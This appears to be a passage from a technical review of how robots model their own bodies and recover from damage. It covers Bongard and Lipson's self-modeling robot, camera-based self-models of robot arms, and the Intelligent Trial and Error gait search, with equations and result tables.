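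Accounts differ on how the researchers measured tilt. Koos and colleagues write that an external camera recorded the robot's orientation and warn that noisy onboard sensors could have made the modeling much harder. The 2006 paper lists two tilt sensors on the robot, and Bongard and Lipson also write that the robot measured its own orientation. If Koos and colleagues are right, the result applies less directly to a robot working alone.

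They also object to the method itself. The software models the whole body, so it may use movements and computing time on parts that don't affect walking. They doubt that about 16 actions are enough, since Bongard and Lipson's own earlier simulations needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify the body consistently. Even a correct body model doesn't protect against the reality gap, because the procedure doesn't steer the gait search away from movements that the simulator handles badly.

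Of the method's problems, computing time has eased the most since 2006, when a run took five hours. Koos and colleagues point out that most of the work takes place in simulation, so the same procedure gets faster as computers do. A faster processor still does not make the robot's 16 movements any safer.

### The soccer robots that came first

Bongard told The Engineer that this was the first robot able to build a description of its own body. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disagreed in a letter to the journal Science, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (2007). *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf* (2022), a blog's copy of one of his web pages, credits Alexander Gloye-Förster and his team with building the first such machines in 2004. The account is not neutral, because by the time Schmidhuber wrote the page, Gloye-Förster had joined IDSIA, the Swiss institute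 whose website hosted it.

The machines were small wheeled robots that played in RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. A camera above the field tracked them, and a central computer sent them commands by radio. This loop had a delay of about a tenth of a second. At 2 meters per second a robot covers 20 cm in that time, so the computer was always steering by outdated positions. Behnke, Egorova and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each robot's current position.

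In *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues (2005) turned this kind of predictor into a simulator. The program takes seven numbers for each of the last six video frames: two for the robot's position, two for its orientation and three for the command it received. From these 42 numbers it predicts the robot's next position and orientation. It can then feed its predictions back in to move a virtual robot across a virtual field one frame at a time. The learned simulator reproduced the slips and overshoots of real driving better than the team's simple physical model, whose paths were too smooth. The team wanted a simulator they could retrain after changing a robot's wheels or weight. They did not test damage in this paper.

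*Reinforcing the Driving Quality of Soccer Playing Robots by Anticipation*, a second article from 2005, describes an experiment in which Gloye and his co-authors disconnected one of a robot's four motors. Schmidhuber's page reproduces part of the article. The robot could no longer drive a precise path, so the central computer tracked its movements for a while, learned how it now responded to commands, and corrected the commands. The robot then drove accurately again, though somewhat more slowly. Gloye and his co-authors considered preparing a separate three-wheel controller, but they point out that it would not help with a motor that has overheated and delivers only part of its power. The learned correction can handle a partial failure without anyone defining it in advance.

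Whether the soccer robots modeled themselves depends on how much a self-model must contain. If it only has to predict how the robot will move, they had one, and they used it to recover from damage before the four-legged robot did. But their model related commands to motion without representing the robot's parts, so it could not have shown which wheel had failed. In their paper, Bongard and colleagues make a narrower claim than Bongard made to the press. They write that theirs was the first physical system to recover its own topology, meaning the arrangement of its parts, with little prior knowledge. The soccer robots don't contradict that claim. They also did not choose their movements to discriminate between competing models, and had less need to, because a wheeled robot can drive around a flat field for as long as it takes to collect camera data, at almost no risk. The soccer team therefore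 has the better claim to the first recovery with a learned model of a robot's own motion, and Bongard and colleagues to the first inference of a body's structure by experiment.

### What later researchers kept

In *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (2009), Bongard extended the method to groups of robots, showing that four-legged robots with similar bodies can model themselves faster by sharing their self-models. This would suit a company with a fleet of identical machines, provided that one robot's damage doesn't end up in another robot's model.

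The other extension is to the robot's surroundings. Commenting on the 2006 paper in Science, Christoph Adami compared the modeling to dreaming about past actions and asked whether it could extend to mapping an environment, as Bownds (2007) recounts in *Robot Dreams*. Bongard (2007), in *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration*, applied the same approach to building physical models of the environment. In principle, this could help distinguish a shortened leg from soft ground, because software could test candidate bodies and candidate terrains against the same reading. It would then need movements for which the two kinds of model predict different readings.

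Koos and colleagues kept the self-model but did not use it to diagnose damage. Their six-legged robot carries a simulation of its undamaged body and never updates it. After damage, the software tests a few gaits on the robot, records how far each one departs from the simulation, and learns to avoid gaits that are likely to do so. A gait that hardly uses the broken leg will work about as well in reality as in the outdated simulation. They report that 25 tests and 20 minutes of running time produced substantially better gaits than they obtained with the 2006 algorithm. Their comparison suggests that a robot can often recover without an accurate model of its damage if it can identify which of the simulation's predictions are unreliable.

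Lipson's later work kept the learned self-model but stopped trying to limit the number of movements. Solar Daily describes a robotic arm that made about 1,000 random movements to train a neural-network model of itself, and the work described in The Engineer's *Robots learn resilience by observing their motions* used data from video. A thousand random movements are practical for an arm bolted to a bench, but not for a legged robot that has just been damaged on a slope. For that robot, choosing each movement for what it will reveal remains the most useful part of the 2006 method.

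## Learning the body from camera images

In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson described their robotic arm, which trained a model of itself on about 1,000 random movements. Its neural network predicted the position of the end effector, the gripper or tool at the tip of the arm. This is enough for picking up an object from a clear table, but on a crowded table the elbow may knock something over, which a model of only the tip can't predict.

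Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) used cameras to model an arm's whole surface in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*. Cameras also make some kinds of damage much easier to identify. The 2006 robot's software had to infer a shortened leg from tilt, whereas a camera pointed at the leg would show it directly. However, the robot needs a camera with a good view of its body.

### A network that stores a shape

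The model is a neural network with two inputs, a point in space and the angles of the arm's joints. Its output is the distance from that point to the nearest part of the robot's surface. The distance is positive outside the body, zero on the surface and negative inside, so mathematicians call this a signed distance function:

$$d(X, A) = F\big(C(X),\,K(A)\big)$$

$X$ stands for the three coordinates of the point and $A$ for the joint angles. In the network, $C$ processes the point, $K$ processes the angles, and $F$ combines the two results into a distance. Planning software can use this distance to check, for example, whether a movement would make the forearm touch a shelf. It enters points on the shelf together with the joint angles the arm would have. If the distance at any of those points is zero or less, the arm would hit the shelf there.

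Nobody has to measure these distances to train the network. Depth cameras record points on the robot's surface, from which software can also work out the direction the surface faces. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty with three parts:

$$L = \int_{\Omega}\bigl|\,|\nabla d| - 1\,\bigr| \;+\; \int_{\Omega_0}\bigl(|d| + 1 - \langle \nabla d,\, n\rangle\bigr) \;+\; \int_{\Omega\setminus\Omega_0} e^{-\alpha |d|}$$

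$\Omega$ is all the space around the robot, $\Omega_0$ is the observed surface, $n$ is the direction the surface faces, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A true distance grows by one centimeter for every centimeter one moves straight away from the surface, and the first part penalizes any other rate of change. The second part requires the distance to be zero on the surface and to increase outward. The third part penalizes values close to zero everywhere else, which discourages the network from putting a surface in empty space.

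Chen and colleagues placed four depth cameras around a small commercial robot arm and one above it. The arm moved at random, and after each movement the software merged the five views into one three-dimensional scan. They collected 7,888 scans in roughly 17.5 hours, at about 8 seconds each, and used 90 percent of them to train a network. Training took about another day on one graphics processor. The network takes up only 1.1 megabytes, and the researchers report that it is accurate to within about one percent of the arm's workspace.

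They mostly used simulation to test how useful the model was for planning. In the hardest task, the arm had to touch a small sphere without hitting a 20-centimeter block. In 95 of 100 cases, the planner found a route that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of those routes worked. Learning the whole shape also helped predict the tip's position. When the researchers reused the part of the network that processes joint angles, the error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design that had learned only the tip's position.

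### Detecting, diagnosing and relearning

After damage, the software first compares two errors. One is the difference between the shape the model predicts and the shape the cameras record now. The other is the difference between the same prediction and a scan from before the damage, with the joints at the same angles. In symbols, the comparison is

$$\Delta = \text{dist}\big(S(A),\,O_{\text{now}}\big) - \text{dist}\big(S(A),\,O_{\text{before}}\big)$$

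where $S(A)$ is the predicted surface and each $O$ is a scan. The subtraction removes the error that the model already had on the healthy arm, so a large $\Delta$ suggests that the body has changed.

The second step is diagnosis. The software runs the model in reverse, looking for the joint angles that would best explain the shape in the scan:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_{A}\ \text{dist}\big(S(A),\,O_{\text{now}}\big)$$

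It does this by trying a large number of random angles and keeping the best match. It then compares the inferred angles with the ones it had commanded. For an arm with four joints and a fault in the third, two such comparisons might look like this:

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First command | 20° | −35° | 10° | 60° |
| Angles inferred from the scan | 21° | −34° | 90° | 58° |
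| Second command | −50° | 15° | −40° | 0° |
| Angles inferred from the scan | −49° | 16° | 89° | 2° |

Joint 3 stays near 90 degrees whatever the command, so its motor has probably failed. If all the inferred angles match the commands but the shape is still wrong, the software classifies the fault as a change in the body's shape rather than a motor failure.

One scan can show which joint is in the wrong place, but it takes at least two to show that the joint is stuck. A joint with a permanent 45-degree offset, like the one in Cully and colleagues' arm, would also be in the wrong place in the first scan. In the example above, its inferred angles would be 55 and 5 degrees, each 45 degrees from the commanded angle. The paper nevertheless describes one scan as enough for both detection and diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' rule covers only joints that stay at one angle or take random ones, although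 a rule for offsets would be easy to add.

In the third step, the arm makes more random movements and the software continues training the old network on the new scans.

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on two changes to the real arm. In one, they unplugged a motor's data cable, which left its joint at 90 degrees. In the other, they attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end of the arm. The software detected both changes and classified both correctly. The stick is probably the more informative test, because ordinary software could have detected an unresponsive motor, but no joint sensor would register a longer arm.

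Retraining needed 50 new scans and took 8.13 minutes on average. The paper is unclear on whether that time includes the scans, which take nearly 7 minutes at 8 seconds each. Even 15 minutes in total is far less than the original 17.5 hours of data collection and day of training. The old network already modeled most of the arm correctly, so it needed little retraining.

The procedure assumes that either a motor has failed or the shape has changed, but not both. Chen and colleagues leave the combined case to future work. A robot that falls down stairs could easily bend a link and break a motor at the same time. The search for joint angles would then use a model of a straight arm to fit a bent one, and it could wrongly identify a healthy joint as faulty.

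### Replacing five depth cameras with one ordinary camera

Five depth cameras need careful calibration, and merging their views adds noise. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) instead used only 2D color images from a single camera, placed one meter from an arm 44 cm tall. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025.

The software turns each image into a silhouette, with every pixel marked as robot or background. It trains the network by predicting what the silhouette should look like, a process known as rendering. Each pixel corresponds to a straight line, or ray, from the camera into the scene. The software picks 64 points along the ray and runs the network on each one. For every point, the network returns a density $\sigma$, which indicates whether the robot occupies the point, and a visibility $\alpha$, which indicates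 whether the camera could see it. The predicted value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum of their products:

$$\text{Pred}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_{ijk}\,\alpha_{ijk}$$

If the ray misses the arm, all the densities should be zero and so should the pixel. If it hits the arm, the visible points on the near side should add up to about one, while the points behind them contribute nothing because their visibility is zero. The training program compares the predicted image with the real silhouette $\text{GT}$, pixel by pixel:

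$$L = \frac{1}{W \times H}\sum_{i,j}\left(\text{Pred}_{ij} - \text{GT}_{ij}\right)^2$$

$W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height, both 100 pixels here. If the model puts the forearm slightly too low, it will wrongly predict background in a strip of pixels along the forearm's top edge and robot in a strip along the bottom edge. Each completely wrong pixel adds 0.0001 to the penalty, so training shifts the predicted forearm upward, which shrinks the strips.

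A single silhouette contains almost no information about depth. Hu and colleagues get around this with the arm's first two joints, which turn and tilt everything above them. To the camera, an arm that turns through 30 degrees looks the same as a still arm seen by a camera that has moved 30 degrees around it. One fixed camera can therefore supply many viewpoints. The software makes the conversion explicitly, by rotating each point's coordinates according to the angles $A_0$ and $A_1$ of those joints:

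$$X' = \big(R_{\text{pitch}}(A_1)\,R_{\text{yaw}}(A_0)\big)^{-1} X$$

This formula contains the axes of two of the arm's four joints, and the camera has to point at where they cross. The network learns the rest of the arm. The method therefore relies on some prior assumptions about how the robot moves, although the abstract presents it as free of them. Damage that moved either axis would make the conversion wrong, and further training might not correct it.

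At 333 kilobytes, the model is smaller than its predecessor, but it was harder to train because most of each image is background and the network tended to settle on predicting a completely black image. The researchers restarted training whenever this happened, and used only the middle of the image for the first 200 rounds.

The paper reports 12,000 images, 10,000 for training and validation and 2,000 for testing. Each movement had to finish within about a second, so collecting that many images would take at most about 3.3 hours. However, according to the methods section, the 10,000 were selected at random from a data set that covered the arm's whole range in 9-degree steps. Four joints with 21 positions each have 194,481 combinations, so the arm may have made many more than 12,000 movements.

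To simulate damage from an overload, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The model's predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images and plotted the remaining mismatch with the real silhouettes. Retraining reduced the mismatch and made the predicted shape follow the bend.

### Prediction error and useful movement

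In both studies, "recovery" means that the model's predictions became accurate again. Chen and colleagues measured the error of the predicted shape, and Hu and colleagues measured the error of the predicted image. Both teams also had their arms perform tasks, such as touching a sphere or following a spiral with the tip, but they report those results for undamaged arms. Neither paper gives a success rate for the damaged arm before and after retraining. The experiments therefore demonstrate a necessary step toward damage recovery, but they do not test whether a damaged arm can perform its tasks again after retraining.

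The last step should often work. The planning software depends on the model, and it performed well with an accurate model of a healthy arm, so it should do about as well with an accurate model of a bent one. If a stuck motor fixes one joint at 90 degrees, however, the arm can no longer reach some positions, and even a perfect self-model can't change that. The model can only help the software find out which positions are still within reach.

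Image error is also a rather coarse measure of accuracy. Given the camera's distance and field of view, each pixel in Hu and colleagues' images covers about 8 millimeters at the arm. If the arm stands upright and its base tilts by one degree, the tip also moves about 8 millimeters, which shifts the silhouette by one pixel at the tip and by less farther down. An error of that size is enough to make a gripper miss a bolt.

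Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a model can fit images well without having the robot's joints right. They use images to learn the arm's appearance and which parts move together, and they identify the joint axes separately from a small number of measured tip positions. On a real six-joint arm, the median error in the predicted tip position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. Other work makes the picture of the arm more realistic, which doesn't necessarily make the predicted gripper position more accurate. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reconstructs an arm's surface texture and individual links from ordinary photographs taken from several sides, and criticizes earlier image-based self-models as slow to render and hard to train.

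### Control by watching the result

A robot that can watch itself while it works doesn't need such an accurate model of its body. *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at MIT that uses this fact. The system is meant for soft or cheaply made robots. Many of these have no joint sensors, and some have no joints, so they can't use a model that requires joint angles as input.

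The network takes one camera image $I$ and estimates how every visible or hidden point of the robot would move if the motor commands changed slightly:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

Here $\delta u$ is a small change in the commands and $\delta x$ is the resulting movement of point $x$. $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities with one entry for each combination of motor and direction. Engineers normally derive it from a robot's design, but Li and colleagues learned it from two to three hours of video of the robot carrying out random commands, recorded by twelve depth cameras.

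After training, one camera is enough. About 12 times a second, the software compares where points on the robot are with where they should be, uses $J$ to choose a command that would reduce the difference, and sends it. Then it looks again. Suppose that a fingertip is 30 mm from its target, and that the model predicts 10 mm of movement per unit of command when the true figure has fallen to 6 mm. The first command, of 3 units, moves the fingertip only 18 mm and leaves 12 mm to go. The next leaves 4.8 mm, then 1.9 mm, then 0.8 mm. In general, if the real movement is $g$ times the predicted one, the error $e$ after each correction is

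$$e_{n+1} = (1 - g)\,e_n$$

This shrinks as long as $g$ is between 0 and 2. The model can therefore be wrong by a wide margin, and the software doesn't need to detect the error. The method fails if $g$ is zero, as with a dead motor, or negative, as with crossed wires. The software would keep sending commands to the dead motor.

Li and colleagues tested this tolerance by gluing a rod with 350 grams of weights to the top of a soft, wrist-like platform, which made it tilt visibly at rest. Without retraining, the software still steered the platform through a rotation, and the platform ended 7.3 mm from its target position. On an undamaged commercial robotic hand, the errors were under 3 degrees per joint and under 4 mm per fingertip. The weights disturbed the platform without damaging it. But the test measured where the robot ended up, which reflects useful function more closely than image error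 does.

According to MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves*, training the system still requires several cameras and has to start from scratch for each robot. The system also can't sense force or touch, which limits it in tasks that depend on contact. Daniela Rus, one of the researchers, suggests in the article that control by vision could help legged robots cross uneven terrain, but the experiments used hands, arms and the wrist-like platform, not walking robots.

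### A camera inside the robot

Avtges and colleagues' damaged wrist uses the same kind of actuator as the platform in the MIT experiment. Each actuator is a plastic cylinder with a lattice cut into its wall, and it lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. Such materials are called architected materials because their properties come largely from a designed internal structure. Six of these cylinders support a plate, and a camera inside the wrist is pointed at a marker printed on the plate. The camera moves with the robot and always has the same simple target in view.

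This self-model estimates how much force is pushing or twisting the wrist, based on the position of the plate and the angles of the motors. A cut weakens a cylinder, so the same position then corresponds to a smaller force, and the old estimates are wrong.

Avtges and colleagues list 54 places where a cut or a burn can damage one cylinder. They assume that a cylinder stops working after more than three such injuries, which leaves about 26,000 possible combinations. Recording data on all of them would be hopeless. In a springy lattice, though, the effects of separate cuts roughly add up, so data on single injuries go a long way. The researchers recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders and trained a network $W$ that predicts the forces for a given type of damage. They then chose 30 representative damage states, $z_1$ to $z_{30}$. When new damage occurs, the software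 describes the cylinder as a weighted mixture of them:

$$\hat{y}(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\,W(P, z_i)$$

$P$ is the measured position and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted force and torque. Only the weights $a_i$ have to change, and a standard least-squares calculation finds the best ones. For a single cylinder, the whole process takes 37 seconds: 30 to collect readings, 5 to prepare them and 2 to calculate the weights. Across cuts at every vertical position on a cylinder, this process reduced the squared error of the force estimates by 87 percent on average. On the complete wrist, it reduced the error by an average of 49 percent.

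The researchers also had a conventional robot arm slide the wrist along a curved surface, using only the wrist's force estimates to stay in contact. The intact wrist touched the surface for 85 percent of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, the arm lost contact before the end of the path. With the new weights, contact returned to 85 percent, averaged over three trials.

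This is the most direct evidence of restored function in these camera-based studies, but it comes from only three trials. The task was also fairly lenient. According to the paper, the estimates only had to point in the right direction and keep a consistent scale, so a wrist with sizable force errors could still have passed. The wrist served only as a sensor, so the experiment doesn't show that its damaged cylinders could still move a load.

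To find the weights, the software also needs the true forces during the 30 or 60 seconds of data collection. A separate force sensor supplied them in the laboratory. Avtges and colleagues suggest that a robot could pick up an object of known weight instead, which seems practical for a machine that can carry a calibration weight.

### How far these robots are from the field

The experiments differ in how much equipment they need outside the robot and in what the researchers measured at the end:

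| | Equipment for the first training | Cameras afterwards | Change to the robot | New data needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five depth cameras around the arm | The same five | Stuck joint; added stick | 50 scans | Error in predicted shape |
| Hu and colleagues | One ordinary camera, 1 m away | The same one | Bent link | 10 to 10,000 images | Error in predicted image |
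| Li and colleagues | Twelve depth cameras | One, outside the robot | Added weight | None | Distance from target position |
| Avtges and colleagues | Motion tracking and a force sensor | One, inside the wrist | One cylinder burned, one cut | About a minute of readings | Share of path in contact |

The equipment for the first training matters least, because a manufacturer can do the training in a laboratory before the robot leaves. The robot has to carry whatever it needs after the damage. Hu and colleagues propose that a mobile robot at a nuclear disaster site could watch its arm with its own cameras. This is plausible for an arm that works in front of the body, but less so for legs, which are underneath the body much of the time.

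An onboard camera can also move. If a fall turns it by one degree, an arm one meter away appears to shift by about 17 mm, or two pixels at Hu and colleagues' resolution. The software could mistake this for a change in the arm. This is similar to confusing a short leg with soft ground, but it should be easier to resolve because a turned camera also shifts the background.

A camera can instead point outward from the robot's body. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) presents a self-model learned from a single first-person camera on a robot with 12 independently driven movements, with no prior information about its shape. Such a camera doesn't need to see the limbs, because changes in the scene carry information about how the robot has moved. But the scene also changes when the robot slips or something else moves past, and an outward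 view by itself doesn't show which part has broken.

Finding the robot in the image is another obstacle. Hu and colleagues painted their arms black and blue, placed them in front of a uniform background, and removed from the images everything that stayed still. Outdoors, the background moves, the light changes, and mud can cover the paint. Software that separates objects from a cluttered scene could probably replace the use of color to find the robot, but the published recovery test didn't need it.

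Most of these robots also stood on a fixed base, so their joint angles determined where every part was. A walking robot's joint angles determine its shape but not its speed, which also depends on weight, friction and whether the feet slip. The 2006 robot's self-model covered some of these factors, but a signed distance function covers none of them, so a walking robot that used one would also need a simulator.

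Retraining by random movement is also risky for a damaged robot. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing informative movements, as the 2006 robot did, so that retraining needs less data.

Hu gave The Engineer the example of a robot arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of alignment, watches itself, adjusts its movements and goes back to welding. The method suits a factory arm well because the arm has a fixed base and the factory has room for a camera and a floor clear of rubble. Technicians nearby can also repair the arm, so the benefit would be a shorter stoppage. A robot in a flooded tunnel has much more to gain from a self-model it can update alone, but nobody in these studies has tested one under such conditions yet.

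## Searching for a movement that still works

A robot with a broken leg doesn't need a model of the break if it can find a gait that works anyway. Cully and colleagues used this idea in Intelligent Trial and Error, the search method that restored their six-legged robot's speed. In *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, a page hosted by the French computer science laboratory Loria, they compare the method to finding a limp that spares a painful knee without knowing what is wrong with the knee.

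The six-legged robot has too many possible gaits to test them all. Each gait is defined by 36 numbers, six for each leg. The numbers set how far and when the joints swing, and how long they stay in the higher position. Each number can take 21 values, so there are 21<sup>36</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible gaits. A trial on the real robot takes about 8 seconds, so an hour of testing covers only about 450. Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the searching in simulation, before any damage.

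### Building the map

An algorithm called MAP-Elites builds the behavior-performance map. As Mouret and Clune explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), it looks for the best solution of every type, whereas most optimization algorithms look for one best solution or a small set of good ones. Engineers choose what defines a type, which here is the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Five levels for each of six legs give 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, types, and the map has one cell for each.

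The algorithm works as follows:

1. It generates 400 random gaits and simulates each for five seconds, recording how far the robot walks and how long each leg touches the ground. Each gait goes into the cell for its type. If two gaits belong in the same cell, only the faster one stays.
2. It copies a gait from a randomly chosen cell and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5 percent chance of changing. On average, the copy differs from the original in just under two numbers.
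3. It simulates the copy. If the matching cell is empty or contains a slower gait, the copy goes in.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has run 40 million simulations.

An altered copy often lands in a different cell from the original. Mouret and Clune argue that searching for all types together is more efficient than searching for each separately, because a small change to a good gait of one type may produce a good gait of another. Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, using 20 million simulations for each. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 meters per second, while random sampling filled about 8,600 with gaits that averaged 0.06.

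A cell can stay empty because no gait fits it or because the search missed one. The researchers expected to find no gait in which the robot's feet never touch the ground. But according to Loria, the algorithm found one in which the robot flips onto its back and crawls on its elbows.

Computing one map took two weeks on a 16-core machine, at roughly 33 simulations a second. The simulated robot was always intact and walked on flat ground. The collection is varied enough that, for any given leg, some gaits hardly use it, even though the software never searched for gaits suited to a missing leg.

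### Correcting the map after damage

After damage, the map's predictions are wrong for every gait that relies on the damaged part. Testing all 13,000 gaits would take about 29 hours. The software instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. In this case the unknown function is the error in the map. After some trials, the predicted speed of gait $x$ is

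$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{m})$$

Here $m(x)$ is the speed stored in the map for gait $x$, $\mathbf{s}$ lists the speeds measured in the trials so far, and $\mathbf{m}$ lists the speeds the map predicted for those same gaits. The residuals are $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{m}$. The list $\mathbf{k}$ contains the correlation between gait $x$ and each tested gait, and the table $\mathbf{K}$ contains the correlations among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Using $\mathbf{K}$ keeps the software from counting nearly the same evidence twice when two tested gaits are alike.

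A formula called the kernel supplies the correlations. It depends on the distance $d$ between two gaits, measured in the six contact shares:

$$k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\rho} + \frac{5d^2}{3\rho^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,d/\rho}$$

The constant $\rho$, which Cully and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how far the result of one trial spreads across the map. If the only difference between two gaits is that one leg spends 25 percentage points more time on the ground, their correlation is 0.75. If that leg is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other, the correlation is 0.06. A failed trial therefore greatly lowers the predictions for similar gaits but barely changes those for very different ones. With $\rho$ at 0.4, one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 percent of the map. At 0.8 it would change about 80 percent, which makes the search faster but could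 rule out a good gait after a few bad trials.

The next gait to try is the one with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction. This exploration term favors gaits unlike any the robot has tried. For the legged robot, the researchers chose a low $\kappa$ of 0.05, since building the map had already done most of the exploring.

Suppose that the map contains only three gaits, and leave out the exploration term and the noise. The robot tries gait A, which has the highest predicted speed, 0.32 meters per second. On the damaged body it reaches only 0.05, so the residual is −0.27. With a single trial, the update formula simply multiplies this residual by each gait's correlation with A:

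| | Map's prediction (m/s) | Correlation with A | Correction (m/s) | New prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 0.32 | 1 | −0.270 | 0.050 |
| Gait B | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.216 | 0.084 |
| Gait C | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.027 | 0.223 |

The robot tries gait C next. If it had followed the original list, it would have tried gait B, which probably depends on the same damaged leg as A.

The search stops when the best speed measured so far is at least 90 percent of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map:

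$$\max(\mathbf{s}) \ge 0.9\,\max_x \mu(x)$$

In the example, the threshold after the first trial is 0.9 × 0.223, or about 0.20, and the robot has reached only 0.05, so the search continues. If gait C then reaches 0.21, the search ends because neither of the other gaits has a higher prediction. The threshold falls as the predictions fall. This matters because a damaged robot may be unable to reach its old speed with any gait. The researchers also set a limit of 20 trials, but only 2 of the 240 runs on the legged robot reached it.

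### Results on a legged robot and an arm

Those 240 runs covered six conditions. For each one, Cully and colleagues ran the search five times with each of eight separately built maps. The table gives median speeds, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) |
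| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) |

The same search reached 0.32 meters per second on the intact robot. The robot kept 75 percent of that speed with a shortened leg and 53 percent with two legs missing. According to the paper's abstract, the robot adapts in less than two minutes. Most runs on the damaged robot were that fast, with a median of 66 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 134 seconds and 16 trials.

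The median reading from the robot's depth camera was only 2.2 percent below the hand measurement, so this part of the method doesn't depend on laboratory equipment. The camera software gave nonsensical distances when the robot flipped over, and the researchers scored those trials as zero, though a flip on a rocky slope could end the mission.

The method also doesn't need to distinguish a damaged body from bad ground, a problem that makes diagnosis difficult. It rejects a gait that fails, whatever the cause. According to Loria's page, the university once waxed the floor the day before an important visit, and the robot's usual gait stopped working. The researchers ran the search, and the robot was walking again a few minutes later. In simulations with one leg removed, the search used maps built for flat ground and found gaits faster than 0.2 meters per second in fewer than 15 trials on slopes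 of up to 10 degrees. It did worse on steeper slopes.

In the paper, the search starts when performance drops by at least an amount the user sets. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that switches a healthy robot to three legs, because the search on an undamaged robot took a median of 24 seconds and generally ended with a good gait.

The second test used a 62 cm robotic arm with eight joints that all move in one plane. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin 10 cm wide. Its map contained about 11,200 gripper positions, each with one set of joint angles that reaches it. The researchers created 14 kinds of damage by locking joints at 45 degrees or offsetting them by 45 degrees, alone or in combination, and ran the search 15 times for each. In 12 of the 14 conditions, every run succeeded, with a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, the arm reached the bin in 60 and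 80 percent of runs.

The arm had some successful runs in every condition, so the statement on Loria's page that it "always figured out a way" to perform its task is true only in that sense. Cully and colleagues attribute the failures to the map, which stored only one set of joint angles per gripper position. The damaged arm needed very different angles from those that suited the healthy one, and the search could not find movements that the map did not contain.

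### How much the map contributes

To find out which parts of the method matter, Cully and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They did this in simulation, because the same tests would have taken months on the real robot and repeatedly worn it out. Each version ran 480 times on a robot that had lost one of its six legs:

| Version | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
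|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, with gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, with a Gaussian process that ignores the stored speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map, with gradual adjustment of one gait | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, Gaussian process on the 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, gradual adjustment of the 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Neither version without a map produced a working gait in 17 trials, and 150 trials barely helped. With a map, even picking gaits at random and keeping the best reached about 80 percent of the full method's speed. Most of the recovery therefore comes from having thousands of good and varied gaits ready. The Gaussian process adds a smaller, consistent gain, but only when it starts from the speeds stored in the map. Without them, it has too few trials to learn which regions of the map are promising.

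The choice of types mattered less. In further simulations, the researchers sorted gaits by body tilt, energy use and other measures, and even by six measures drawn at random from a list of 63. The robot still recovered well.

### When the simulation is wrong

A simulator is inaccurate even for an undamaged robot. In the comparison with random sampling, the fastest simulated gait reached 0.40 meters per second, while the real undamaged robot reached a median of 0.32. The rule that stops the search at 90 percent may explain part of the difference, but errors in simulating friction and other details probably contribute too. The Gaussian process corrects for these errors in the same way as for damage, because it uses only the fact that a gait was slower than predicted, not the cause.

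T-Resilience, the algorithm with which Koos and colleagues steer a robot away from gaits that its simulation predicts badly, has no library. It generates new gaits in simulation after the damage. For each gait $c$ that the robot tests, the error is

$$D(c) = \left|f_{\text{sim}}(c) - f_{\text{real}}(c)\right|$$

where $f$ is the gait's performance. A regression model predicts $D$ for untested gaits, and the search looks for gaits with high simulated performance and a low predicted $D$. For example, it might pass over a gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 and a predicted error of 0.25 in favor of one with a simulated speed of 0.20 and an error of 0.02.

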